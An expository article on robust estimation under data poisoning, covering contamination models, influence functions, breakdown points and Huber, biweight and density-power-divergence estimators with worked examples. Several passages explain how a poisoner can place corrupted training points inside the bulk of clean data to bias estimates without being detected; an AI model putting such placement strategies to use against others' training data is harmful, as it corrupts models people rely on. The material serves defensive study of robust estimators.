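# Robust estimation under data poisoning in high dimensions

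## What robust estimation promises and what a poisoner can do

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay reliable when the data do not quite fit the assumed model. In the lecture course *Robust statistics*, Loh (2023) asks that estimates have near-optimal accuracy on clean data, change only slightly under small deviations from the model, and not fail catastrophically under larger ones. Statisticians first had faulty instruments and typing errors in mind. The same methods are now also used against data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training data to change the fitted model. For example, a company that trains its spam filter on messages reported by users lets strangers supply part of its training data.

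The word "robust" has other uses. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) covers robustness to contaminated data, robustness to heavy-tailed data (where uncorrupted observations are sometimes very large), and privacy preservation as a form of robustness. Robustness to contamination is the most relevant to poisoning.

### One bad value in ten

The ten measurements 4.1, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 4.9, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 5.9 have a mean and a median of 5.0. If a clerk enters the 4.1 as 410, the mean jumps to 45.6, while the median rises to 5.15. An even larger entry would raise the mean further, without limit, but leave the median at 5.15, because the median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it.

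The common rule of rejecting any value more than three standard deviations from the mean never rejects anything in a sample of ten. An outlier inflates the standard deviation along with its own distance from the mean, and the ratio of that distance to the standard deviation cannot exceed 9/√10, about 2.85. If two outliers have the same value, the ratio for each is at most 1.90. Loh lists this effect, called masking, among the reasons for not relying on a separate cleaning step, because outliers may be hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to begin with.

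### From Huber to Hampel

According to the history in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), Box seems to have introduced the term "robustness" in 1953, and Tukey pointed out around 1960 how sensitive some standard procedures are to minor deviations from their assumptions. The mathematical theory starts with Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), which studies how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when part of the data comes from somewhere else. Huber found estimators between the mean and the median that are, in a precise sense, the most robust. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Hampel (1992) regards Huber's paper as the founding paper of the field because it was the first to give a general mathematical meaning to the idea that a model holds approximately.

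Frank Hampel supplied two further tools, both of which go back to his 1968 thesis. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defined the breakdown point, and *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treated what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Hampel recalled in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) that he meant the two to work together, because a derivative describes only small disturbances and he wanted some indication of how far from the model it could still be used.

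### The measures

Huber's contamination model treats the data as a mixture:

F = (1 − ε)G + εK

The contaminated distribution is F = (1 − ε)G + εK, where G is the clean distribution, ε is the contaminated share, and K is any distribution, whether it arises naturally or an adversary chooses it. If G has mean zero, the mean of F is ε times the mean of K, so any positive ε allows an arbitrarily large error in the mean.

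An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses over the n data points, or solves the matching sum of score equations. For a centre θ:

minimise Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ), or solve Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0, with ψ = ρ′

The squared loss gives the mean and the absolute loss gives the median. Huber's estimator uses a score that grows with distance up to a cut-off and then stays flat. If the score instead returns to zero for distant points, the estimator is called redescending, and very remote points no longer affect the estimate.

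Robustness has a price on clean data. For symmetric data and a smooth enough score, an M-estimator of a centre has a variance of about V/n in large samples, with V = E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])². Relative efficiency compares this with the best achievable value:

relative efficiency = V(best estimator) / V(robust estimator), both on clean data

On standard normal data the mean is best, with V = 1. The median has V = π/2, so its relative efficiency is 2/π, or 64%. This means a median of 100 clean observations is about as accurate as a mean of 64. Few people want to lose that much efficiency. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) gives 95% as the usual target when researchers tune a robust estimator.

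The influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves when an infinitesimal share t of the data goes to a single point x. Write T(G) for the value that the estimator approaches with unlimited data from G, and δₓ for a distribution with all its mass at x. Then:

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)G + tδₓ) − T(G)] / t

In a sample of n, one extra point at x shifts the estimate by roughly IF(x)/n. For standard normal data, the mean has IF(x) = x, which is unbounded, while the median has IF(x) = +1.25 for x above the centre and −1.25 for x below. For M-estimators in general, IF(x) is the score divided by a constant. The largest absolute value of this influence function is the gross-error sensitivity. The average of IF² over clean data is the V of the previous paragraph, which creates a trade-off between robustness and efficiency, because flattening the function to limit the effect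 of the worst point also changes how the estimator uses the good ones. Influence-bounding defences cap or down-weight each point's contribution through its loss, its weight or a clipped gradient. One of them, based on the density power divergence, weights each point by a power of its density under the fitted model.

Maximum bias turns from infinitesimal shares to real ones. It is the largest error that a share ε can cause with unlimited clean data:

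B(ε) = sup over K of |T((1 − ε)G + εK) − T(G)|

For the median of normal data, the worst K puts all its mass on one side of the centre. The contaminated median b then solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the maximum bias is B(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))). Loh shows that no other translation-invariant estimator (one that shifts by a whenever all the data shift by a) has a smaller maximum bias. The table compares B(ε) with the influence function's linear approximation, 1.25ε. Both are calculated directly and given in standard deviations of the clean data.

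| Contaminated share ε | Forecast from the influence function | Maximum bias of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 49% | 0.61 | 2.06 |

Hampel's rule of thumb from 2005 is that such forecasts are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, these levels are 12.5% and 25% contamination, and at 25% the forecast is already more than a quarter too low. More data does not remove the error caused by contamination. With 10,000 observations, the sampling error of the median is about 0.013, but 10% contamination can still move it by 0.14.

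The breakdown point is the share at which maximum bias becomes infinite:

ε* = inf{ε : B(ε) = ∞}

If the parameter has a finite range, as a correlation does, breakdown means that the estimate reaches the edge of that range rather than becoming infinite. The mean has a breakdown point of 0 and the median has one of 1/2. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves that an estimator of the centre cannot have a breakdown point above 1/2 if it moves with the data. The intuition is that if half the points are a copy of the other half, shifted far away, nothing in the data shows which half is clean.

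### Wrong without breaking down

A breakdown point marks only the fraction of bad data at which error becomes unlimited. If someone replaces the lowest of the ten measurements with huge values, one replacement moves the median by 0.15, two by 0.30, three by 0.50 and four by 0.75. A fifth can move it by any amount. With four bad values, the median has not broken down, but it is 5.75, which is above nine of the ten original measurements.

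Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define a measure based on this kind of count. It is the number of observations someone must change to move an estimate by a set amount η, and it becomes the classical breakdown point as η goes to infinity. For the ten measurements and η = 0.5, the answer is three in ten, compared with five in ten for classical breakdown. They call the classical notion very pessimistic because it covers only the worst possible contamination. It can also be far too reassuring, because a poisoner who needs a shift of only 0.5 can achieve it by changing fewer observations than classical breakdown requires.

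Davies and Gather give an example in which the breakdown point means little by itself. They fit a slope through the origin by least squares and clip it to lie between −n and n, where n is the number of observations. No data set can push the estimate outside that range, so its finite-sample breakdown point is 1, the highest possible value. Yet with a thousand observations, one bad point can still produce a slope of 1,000. Hampel objected in 2005 that the example plays with asymptotics, which is fair, but anyone who reports a breakdown point without a maximum bias still leaves out how far bad data can move the estimate.

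Klooster and Nielsen find a less contrived version, in which the outliers all lie just above the largest good observation. The median and the Huber estimator then stay bounded as long as more than half the data is good, but they do not converge to the true centre as the sample grows. Tukey's redescending estimator does converge under their conditions, but one of these is that the outliers lie ever further from the centre as the sample grows, which a poisoner has no reason to ensure.

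### Adversaries and their aims

In the contamination model, an adversary adds points but leaves the clean observations unchanged. The added points are drawn from a distribution K that does not depend on the clean observations. In the finite-sample version, the adversary may look at the clean observations first but can still only add points.

A stronger adversary sees the whole sample and then replaces a share ε of it, so it can delete observations that would have limited the estimate's shift. For the median of normal data, direct calculation gives a worst shift of Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) standard deviations, reached when the adversary moves points from the bottom of the sample to the top. At ε = 10% that is 0.25 standard deviations, against 0.14 when the adversary can only add points. Guarantees for the two settings are therefore not interchangeable, even when both are stated for "10% contamination".

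Some adversaries alter every point slightly, so 100% of the data is contaminated and a breakdown point of 1/2 offers no protection. The size of each change still limits the damage. If every value rises by η, the mean and the median both rise by η. In p dimensions, a rise of η in each coordinate moves the estimated centre a distance of η√p. Hampel preferred to measure deviations by the Prohorov distance, which allows for both a few gross errors and small changes to every point. He considered Huber's model too narrow in theory, though he granted that it captures the most important deviations.

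Adversaries differ in purpose as well as in power. Some attack overall accuracy, choosing the poison that maximises the fitted model's average loss on fresh clean data. Others maximise the loss on one input or a small group of inputs, and usually try to leave the average loss unchanged so that nobody investigates. Maximum bias is relevant to the first kind of attack but can mislead about the second, because a small error in the parameters may cause a large error at the targeted input, and the size of that error depends on the dimension.

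### What "far from the centre" means in p dimensions

Let x have p independent standard normal coordinates. Its squared distance from the mean is the sum of p squares, each with expectation 1 and variance 2, so it averages p with a standard deviation of √(2p). The distance is therefore close to √p, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 whatever the dimension. Most clean points lie in this thin shell, which is called the bulk of the data.

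A point at distance 10 is practically impossible in one dimension, but with p = 100 just under half of all clean points lie further out. A point at distance 5 would then be very unusual, because its distance is about seven standard deviations below average.

An attacker can place poisoned points in that shell. Suppose they are clean draws with every negative coordinate made positive. Their distances from the centre have exactly the same distribution as clean distances, so no rule based on distance can pick them out, and no single coordinate looks extreme. With p = 100 and ε = 10%, direct calculation gives the mean an error of 0.08 in each coordinate and 0.80 in total distance. The coordinate-wise median has errors of 0.114 and 1.14, so it is further from the truth here than the mean, even though its breakdown point is 1/2 and the mean's is 0. Both total errors grow like √p, in line with the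 bound of order ε√p that Loh gives for coordinate-wise medians. The poisoned points do stand out in the direction where all the coordinates add up, but the defender has to find that direction.

The same geometry helps an attacker who targets a chosen input. In a linear model with 100 standard normal features and noise of variance 1, if poisoning moves the coefficient vector by a distance of 0.1, the average squared prediction error rises by 0.01, or one per cent, which few people would notice. But at an input of typical length 10 that points in the same direction as the coefficient error, the prediction moves by 1.0, a full standard deviation of the noise. Few natural inputs point that way, but an attacker who picks the input first can try to poison the data so that the error lines up with it.

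Any influence-bounding defence therefore raises three questions. How much relative efficiency does it lose when the data are clean? What share of contaminated data can it tolerate as p grows, especially when n does not grow much faster? And how much damage can poisoned points do from within the bulk of the data, where their distance and loss may both look normal?

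## Huber's estimator of a centre in one dimension

The simplest case has a single number to estimate: the centre θ of n observations that mostly come from a normal distribution with known standard deviation. Distances here are in units of that standard deviation unless stated otherwise. Huber's score behaves like the mean's, ψ(x) = x, near the centre and like the median's, which depends only on the sign of x, further out:

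ψ_c(x) = x for |x| ≤ c, c for x > c, and −c for x < −c

The matching loss is x²/2 for |x| ≤ c and c|x| − c²/2 for |x| > c. The estimate is the θ that solves Σ ψ_c(xᵢ − θ) = 0. It equals the average of the observations after each one more than c from θ is moved to the nearer of θ − c and θ + c.

When the 4.1 among the ten measurements is mistyped as 410, a robust estimate of their standard deviation is 0.59, so with c = 1.345 the cap is 0.80 from the centre. The 410 then counts as 5.99, and Huber's estimate is 5.19, close to the median of 5.15.

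### Why the score has this shape

Huber derived the score from a game in which a statistician picks an estimator and an opponent who knows the choice picks K to maximize the large-sample variance V. His 1964 theorem requires K to be symmetric about the true centre, so contamination can make the estimate noisier but cannot bias it.

The opponent's best reply is a density that is normal in the middle and has exponential tails. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its distribution function:

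f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ c
f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(c)·exp(−c(|x| − c)) for |x| > c

The total area must be 1, and this ties c to the contaminated share:

2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = ε/(1 − ε)

On a log scale, the exponential tail is the tangent to the normal curve at c. The log of the normal density is concave, so the tangent never lies below it. So f₀ is (1 − ε)φ plus a non-negative function, which makes it a contaminated normal density.

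The proof that neither player can do better has two parts. First, the maximum likelihood score for f₀, −f₀′/f₀, is x in the middle and ±c in the tails. This is exactly ψ_c, so no other estimator in the game has a smaller variance against f₀. Second, no symmetric K gives Huber's estimator a larger variance V = E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])² than f₀ does. Since ψ_c² never exceeds c², contamination can raise E[ψ²] to at most (1 − ε) times its clean value plus εc². It can lower E[ψ′] to no less than (1 − ε) times its clean value. The contamination in f₀ reaches both limits because it all lies beyond c.

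With ε = 10% the equation gives c = 1.14 and a worst-case variance of 1.49. The usual choice, c = 1.345, is minimax for about 5.8% contamination, but people use it because it gives 95% efficiency on clean normal data. On such data E[ψ′] = 2Φ(c) − 1 and E[ψ²] = 2Φ(c) − 1 − 2cφ(c) + 2c²Φ(−c). At c = 1.345 these are 0.821 and 0.710, so V = 0.710/0.821² = 1.053. The largest influence is c/(2Φ(c) − 1) = 1.64. The other rows below come from the same formulas.

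| Estimator | Relative efficiency, clean normal data | Largest influence | Worst variance, 10% symmetric contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (c → 0) | 64% | 1.25 | 1.94 |
| Huber, c = 0.5 | 79% | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| Huber, c = 1.0 | 90% | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Huber, c = 1.14 | 92% | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 95% | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| Huber, c = 2.0 | 99% | 2.10 | 1.66 |
| Mean (c → ∞) | 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

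Robustness seems to require little loss of efficiency here. Giving up 5% of efficiency reduces the largest influence from infinity to 1.64, and giving up another 31 percentage points reduces it only to 1.25. The worst-case variance is also flat around its minimum, so guessing ε wrongly increases it only a little.

The weak point is the assumption that contamination is symmetric, which fits faulty instruments better than a poisoner. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) dropped this assumption in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. They allowed any contamination of the normal distribution and looked for estimators that minimise criteria combining variance with bias.

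### An attack with one point in ten

Suppose 10% of the data are poison, the rest are standard normal with centre 0, and the attacker wants the estimate as far to the right as possible. No poisoned point can add more than c to the score, so the largest bias b solves

0.9·E[ψ_c(X − b)] + 0.1·c = 0, with X standard normal

For small b, the expectation is close to −b(2Φ(c) − 1). With c = 1.345, this gives b ≈ (0.1/0.9) × 1.64 ≈ 0.18, which agrees with the exact solution to two decimals.

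A poisoned point has its full effect on the estimate once it lies c above the estimate, which here means at 1.345 + 0.18 = 1.53. Moving it further out has no additional effect. By direct calculation, about one clean point in eight lies at least 1.53 from the centre, in either direction.

| Estimator | Largest bias at ε = 10% | Nearest poison that achieves it | Clean points at least that far out |
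|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.14 | 0.14 | 89% |
| Huber, c = 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 24% |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 0.18 | 1.53 | 13% |
| Huber, c = 2.0 | 0.23 | 2.23 | 3% |

So the cap limits the damage but does not force the attacker to be visible. It can even help a cautious attacker, because it weakens the pull of clean points in the tails, while poison placed just inside the cap keeps its full pull. Poison at 1.53 moves the mean by only 0.15, less than it moves Huber's estimate. The mean does worse only when the poison lies beyond about 1.8 on average.

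A defender cannot identify any single point at 1.6 or 2.0 as poisoned, but could still compare the number of points in each tail. Among 1,000 observations, about 57 clean ones lie beyond 1.53 on each side, and the attack adds 100 on the right. The defender would easily notice the resulting imbalance of about 157 points on the right to 57 on the left.

An attacker can avoid even this by accepting a slightly smaller error. Let the data have density 0.9·max(φ(x), φ(x − 0.28)). This density is both a normal centred at 0 with 10% contamination and a normal centred at 0.28 with 10% contamination. No amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions, so any estimator must be wrong by at least 0.14 under one of them. The optimality result for the median in Loh uses this construction. The density is symmetric about 0.14, so the mean, the median and Huber's estimator all return 0.14, and the poison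 lies on average only 1.4 from the true centre. An unbalanced attack on Huber's estimator therefore increases the error only from 0.14 to 0.18.

### Scores that return to zero

The usual redescending score is Tukey's biweight:

ψ(x) = x(1 − x²/c²)² for |x| ≤ c, and 0 beyond

With c = 4.685, Tukey's biweight also has 95% efficiency on clean normal data. The density power divergence estimator of a normal mean redescends too, with weights that follow a bell curve.

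The biweight handles gross errors well. With the mistyped 410 it returns about 5.10, nearly the mean of the nine good values. But it is no better than Huber's estimator against an attacker who knows the score. The score peaks at c/√5, about 2.1, where the influence is 1.77 by direct calculation, above Huber's 1.64. A poisoned point roughly 1.5 to 2.7 from the estimate has at least about 90% of that peak influence. If the attacker puts 10% of the data at the worst position, around 2.3, the bias is 0.20. About one clean point in 45 lies further out. The attacker now has to avoid the far tail, but a poisoner who wants to stay hidden would avoid it anyway.

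Redescending scores also bring a computational problem. Huber's loss is convex, so an algorithm can start anywhere, but the biweight's equation can have several solutions, some of them absurd. In the example with 410, the cut-off lies about 2.8 units from the estimate. If an algorithm starts from the mean, 45.6, all ten observations are out of range, so every score is zero and the algorithm stops there. The equation also holds at 410, because the nine good values are out of range and the remaining residual is zero. Starting from the median avoids both solutions. Minimising the loss over all θ also avoids them, but requires a global search.

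### What stays consistent when the scale is unknown

So far we have assumed that the standard deviation of the clean data is known. In practice we must estimate it from contaminated data too, usually with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, rescaled to match the standard deviation on normal data. Klooster and Nielsen show that both the MAD and the interquartile range are inconsistent under contamination. With normal clean data and extreme outliers, both converge to values above the true standard deviation. The MAD stays bounded as long as more than half the data are clean, while the interquartile range needs more than three quarters to be clean.

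Overestimating the scale raises the cap. When 10% of the data lie far out on one side, the MAD is about 14% too large, by direct calculation from their formula. This raises the effective c from 1.345 to 1.54 and the bias of Huber's estimator from 0.18 to 0.20.

Their consistency theorem for redescending scores requires the outliers to recede as the sample grows and the share of good data to exceed 1/(2 − r), where r is the average loss of a clean point divided by the greatest possible loss. For the biweight with the correct scale and normal data, direct calculation gives r = 0.12, so more than 53% of the data must be good. If both conditions hold, the biweight converges to the true centre even when the scale estimate converges to the wrong value.

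The simulations show how slow that convergence can be. Klooster and Nielsen made 20% of the observations outliers, placing them either 1 or 3 standard deviations above the largest good one, and repeated each experiment 100,000 times. These are the average errors with 400 observations:

| Estimator | Outliers 1 above, scale known | Outliers 1 above, MAD | Outliers 3 above, scale known | Outliers 3 above, MAD |
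|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (needs no scale) | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 0.415 | 0.501 | 0.415 | 0.501 |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 0.176 | 0.505 | 0.000 | 0.087 |

With the MAD and the nearer outliers, the biweight does no better than Huber's estimator and clearly worse than the median. The good data extend to about 2.9, which puts the outliers near 3.9. At 20% contamination the MAD is about 38% too large, which raises the biweight's cut-off from 4.7 to 6.5, so the outliers still get substantial weight. The biweight is consistent here, but its error was 0.386 even with 6,400 observations, and it would take far more for the error to become small.

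Underestimating the scale is worse than overestimating it. In a further experiment with 40% contamination and 1,000 observations, the biweight was unbiased when the assumed scale was between 0.55 and 1.3 times the true one. At larger scales, the estimate drifted towards the mean. At smaller scales, it jumped to the outliers, because a narrow enough window fits their tight cluster better than the spread-out good data.

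Klooster and Nielsen prefer least trimmed squares, which finds the h observations with the smallest sum of squared deviations from their average and returns that average. In the table's experiments its error never exceeded 0.002. The user must state or estimate how many observations are good, and a cautiously low number reduces efficiency, to about 7% when a clean sample is trimmed to half. The theory also assumes that outliers lie outside the range of the good data, so it offers no guarantee against poison at 1.6.

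Confidence intervals have the same problem. Even when the biweight estimate of the centre is right, its standard error depends on the scale of the clean data, which neither the MAD nor the interquartile range recovers. A valid interval therefore needs a model of the contamination, and Klooster and Nielsen note that practitioners rarely build one.

### How much contamination causes a given error

Huber's estimator and the median share a breakdown point of 1/2, but they do not resist moderate errors equally well. The threshold breakdown point of Ke and Avella Medina, the smallest share that someone must change to move the estimate by η, brings out the difference. For a non-decreasing score they find it exactly. The most damaging way to change m observations is to take the m smallest and send them far to the right, or the mirror image of this. Write x₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest observation and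 θ̂ for the original estimate. With Huber's score, the estimate can rise by η if

Σ_{i>m} ψ_c(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ̂ − η) + mc ≥ 0

Finding the threshold means trying m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in both directions, until the condition holds.

In a large normal sample the condition simplifies. A replaced point used to contribute −c and now contributes +c, so the required share is −E[ψ_c(X − η)]/(2c), provided that every replaced point already lay beyond the cap. For the median the share is Φ(η) − 1/2. Direct calculation gives:

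| Error to be caused | Share to replace, median | Share to replace, Huber with c = 1.345 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.25 | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.1% | 14.9% |
| 1.0 | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| unlimited | 50% | 50% |

The attacker in this table can delete points as well as add them. At 10% contamination, such an attacker shifts Huber's estimate by 0.33, compared with 0.18 for one who can only add points.

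When the scale is also estimated from the data, changing one observation alters both the centre and the width of the cap, and Ke and Avella Medina can only compute upper and lower bounds on how far the estimate can shift. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the estimate tended to shift further in heavier-tailed samples for the same number of changes. The classical breakdown point does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on the distribution of the data.

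Their real-data example is a trial of calcium and blood pressure with 21 men, 10 on calcium and 11 on placebo. A one-sided test based on Huber's loss finds no significant effect at the 5% level. Changing one man's reading can make the effect significant at that level, but not at the 0.1% level. Because the threshold is estimated from a sample, they also prove that it is approximately normal in large samples and supply a bootstrap for its uncertainty. An analyst can run this check on any data set, but it starts from the data in hand, so if those are already poisoned, it measures how much further the estimate could move.

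### Small changes to every point

Measuring robustness against an attacker who changes every point slightly requires a different measure. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, let this attacker see the whole sample and alter every observation, but limit the total size of the changes. In one version, the root-mean-square change can be at most s. The adversarial influence function is the largest possible shift in the estimate divided by s, in the limit as s goes to zero.

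For an M-estimator of a centre, small changes Δᵢ shift the estimate by about

Σ ψ′(xᵢ − θ̂)Δᵢ / Σ ψ′(xᵢ − θ̂)

The attacker does best by making each change proportional to the slope of the score at that point. The adversarial influence is then the root-mean-square slope divided by the average slope. This ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when the slope is the same at every point, as it is for the mean. The mean is therefore the estimator least vulnerable to small changes everywhere, although it is the most vulnerable to outliers.

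For Huber's estimator, the slope is 1 for the share β of points inside the cap and 0 for the rest. The attacker uses the whole budget on the points inside the cap, so the adversarial influence is 1/√β. On normal data with c = 1.345, β is 0.82 and the influence is 1.10, only 10% worse than the mean's.

The median does much worse. Suppose the attacker moves every point between the true centre and some b up to b. Half the data then lie at b or above, and a tiny further change moves the median to b. The mean squared change is about φ(0)b³/3. For s = 0.1, direct calculation gives b = 0.42, so the attacker alters 16% of the points, none by more than 0.42, and moves the median four times as far as any attack with the same budget can move the mean. Huber's estimator moves by about 0.11. The median's disadvantage grows as the budget gets smaller, because b shrinks only like s^(2/3).

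Lai and Bayraktar also derive the score with the smallest adversarial influence for a given bound on ordinary influence. Like Huber's score, it is flat in the tails, but its slope falls gradually to zero instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at the cap. The gain is slight for normal data. With ordinary influence bounded by 1.64, direct calculation from their solution gives an adversarial influence of 1.09, compared with 1.10 for Huber's score. The median therefore has a serious weakness despite its smaller bias under gross contamination (0.14, compared with 0.18 for Huber's estimator), while Huber's estimator is close to the best available compromise between the two kinds of attack.

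Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, extend the analysis to several parameters at once, including linear regression. When the centre and scale are both unknown, they find the same conflict between resisting outliers and resisting small changes.

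## The density power divergence estimator of a normal mean

Huber's score and the biweight start from a rule for capping or discarding large residuals. *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence* (Basu, Harris and colleagues, 1998) starts instead from a distance between two probability densities. Minimising that distance automatically down-weights outliers, and the method applies to any model with a density, from a normal mean to a classifier.

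### From a distance to a weighted average

Let g be the density of the data and f the density of the model. For α > 0, the density power divergence (DPD) is

d_α(g, f) = ∫ [f^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) f^α g + (1/α) g^(1+α)] dx

For fixed g, the expression in brackets has its minimum of zero at f = g. So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two densities agree. At α = 1 it is the squared L2 distance, ∫(f − g)². As α goes to zero it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose minimiser is the maximum likelihood estimate. Values of α above 1 are possible, but *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Basu and colleagues considered them too inefficient.

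Nobody knows g, but the estimator does not need it. The last term does not involve the model, and the middle term is an average of f^α over the data, so a sample average can replace it. The estimate is the θ that minimises

∫ f_θ^(1+α) dx − (1 + 1/α) · (1/n) Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^α

Write u_θ(x) for the gradient of log f_θ(x) with respect to θ. The gradient of f_θ^α is then α f_θ^α u_θ. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero and dividing by 1 + α gives the estimating equation:

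(1/n) Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^α u_θ(xᵢ) = ∫ f_θ^(1+α) u_θ dx

When α = 0, this is the likelihood equation, which gives every observation full weight. When α > 0, the equation multiplies each observation's contribution by its model density raised to the power α, so a point that is improbable under the fitted model gets little weight. The right-hand side is the expected value of the left-hand side under the model, which keeps the estimate correctly centred on clean data.

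Now take a normal mean in p dimensions with known covariance I. Here u_θ(x) = x − θ, and the right-hand side is zero by symmetry. Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, point out that the same simplification holds whenever ∫f^(1+α) does not depend on the location parameter, as in regression with normal errors. What remains is

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − θ) = 0, with wᵢ = exp(−α|xᵢ − θ|²/2)

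The estimate is a weighted average whose weights depend on the estimate itself, so an algorithm alternates between computing the weights and averaging. The estimate is also the θ that maximises Σ exp(−α|xᵢ − θ|²/2). This is a sum of normal bumps with standard deviation 1/√α, one centred on each observation, and the estimate is the location of its highest peak. At α = 1 the bumps are as wide as the clean distribution. As α shrinks, they widen and the peak moves towards the sample mean.

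For the ten measurements with 4.1 mistyped as 410, a standard deviation of 0.59 and α = 0.22 give an estimate of 5.09. The weights are never zero, so an algorithm that starts from the mean of 45.6 moves to about 5.9 in one step and then converges to 5.09, whereas the biweight got stuck. The equation still has a second solution at 410, where the nine good values have almost no weight.

### What the weights cost on clean data

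With clean data centred at 0, let ψ(x) = x·exp(−α|x|²/2). Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(−α|x|²/2) gives (1+α)^(−p/2) times a normal density with variance 1/(1+α) in each coordinate. The average slope of the score is therefore

(1+α)^(−p/2) · (1 − α/(1+α)) = (1+α)^(−(p+2)/2)

and dividing ψ by it gives the influence function:

IF(x) = (1+α)^((p+2)/2) · x · exp(−α|x|²/2)

By the same trick, the average of ψ² in each coordinate is (1+2α)^(−(p+2)/2). The variance in each coordinate is then V = [(1+α)²/(1+2α)]^((p+2)/2), and since the mean has V = 1,

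relative efficiency = [1 − (α/(1+α))²]^((p+2)/2)

For p = 1, this agrees with the variance of the normal location estimate in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Basu and colleagues, 2026). The other columns of the table are calculated directly from the formula.

| α | p = 1 | p = 10 | p = 100 | p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
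| 0.1 | 98.8% | 95.1% | 65.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 49.3% | 0.25% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 17.8% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In one dimension the DPD estimator is a reasonable alternative to the biweight. At 95% efficiency, which requires α = 0.22, its largest influence is 1.73, compared with 1.77 for the biweight and 1.64 for Huber's estimator. If an attacker puts 10% of the data at the worst position, its bias is 0.19, which is also between the values for the other two.

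The efficiency disappears in high dimensions because clean points get very unequal weights by chance. Their squared distances have a standard deviation of √(2p), so the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of α√(p/2). With α = 0.1 and p = 100 this is 0.71, so a clean point whose squared distance is one standard deviation below average gets twice the weight of an average one. With p = 1,000 it gets nine times the weight. All these points are equally informative, so the unequal weights waste data. The loss becomes serious once α approaches 1/√p.

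Even these efficiencies are optimistic, because they assume a sample large enough for the highest peak to lie near the centre. The bumps have an average height of (1+α)^(−p/2) at the true centre. At each observation, that observation's own bump has height 1 and so contributes 1/n to the average. With α = 0.1 and p = 100, the central peak is about 1/117 high, so a clean sample of fewer than about 117 observations tends to have its highest peak on or beside a single data point. With α = 0.5, that threshold rises to about 640 million observations. An algorithm that starts at the mean may still stop at a lower peak near the centre, but the answer then depends on the starting point and no longer minimises the divergence.

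### The most damaging point

A point at distance r from the centre has influence (1+α)^((p+2)/2) · r · exp(−αr²/2). This is largest at r = 1/√α, where it equals

γ = (1+α)^((p+2)/2) / √(eα)

A larger α brings the most damaging point closer to the centre but also increases the factor in front. Setting the derivative of log γ to zero gives (p+2)/(1+α) = 1/α, so α = 1/(p+1) minimises the largest influence. The most damaging point then lies at distance √(p+1), almost exactly where the clean data are. The last column below shows the effect of tuning α to 95% efficiency instead, as is usual.

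| p | α = 1/(p+1) | Relative efficiency | Distance of worst point | Largest influence | Largest influence at 95% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 83.8% | 1.4 | 1.58 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 95.9% | 3.3 | 3.39 | 3.40 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 99.5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 99.95% | 31.6 | 31.6 | 980 |

Tuning the estimator to 95% efficiency works well in one dimension but very badly in a thousand. In a thousand dimensions, it requires α = 0.010, which puts the most damaging point at distance 9.9 from the centre, while clean points lie at about 31.6. An attacker would place poison much closer to the centre than any clean point, and a filter that removes only distant points would miss it.

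At α = 1/(p+1), the price of robustness is almost nothing, but so is the protection against poison at ordinary distances. Take p = 100, where efficiency is 99.5% and the largest influence is 10.1. To first order, 5% poison at the worst point moves the estimate by 0.05 × 10.1, or about 0.5. For an exact figure, let b be the shift and put all the poison at distance 1/√α beyond the shifted estimate. Balancing the clean and poisoned contributions gives

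b · exp(−αb²/(2(1+α))) = γ · ε/(1−ε)

and b = 0.53. The poison then lies 10.6 from the true centre, and the same poison moves the ordinary mean by 0.05 × 10.6, which is also 0.53. The DPD estimator does better only against more distant poison. A point at distance 20 has an influence of 4.6 instead of the mean's 20, and a point at distance 30 has an influence of 0.6 instead of 30.

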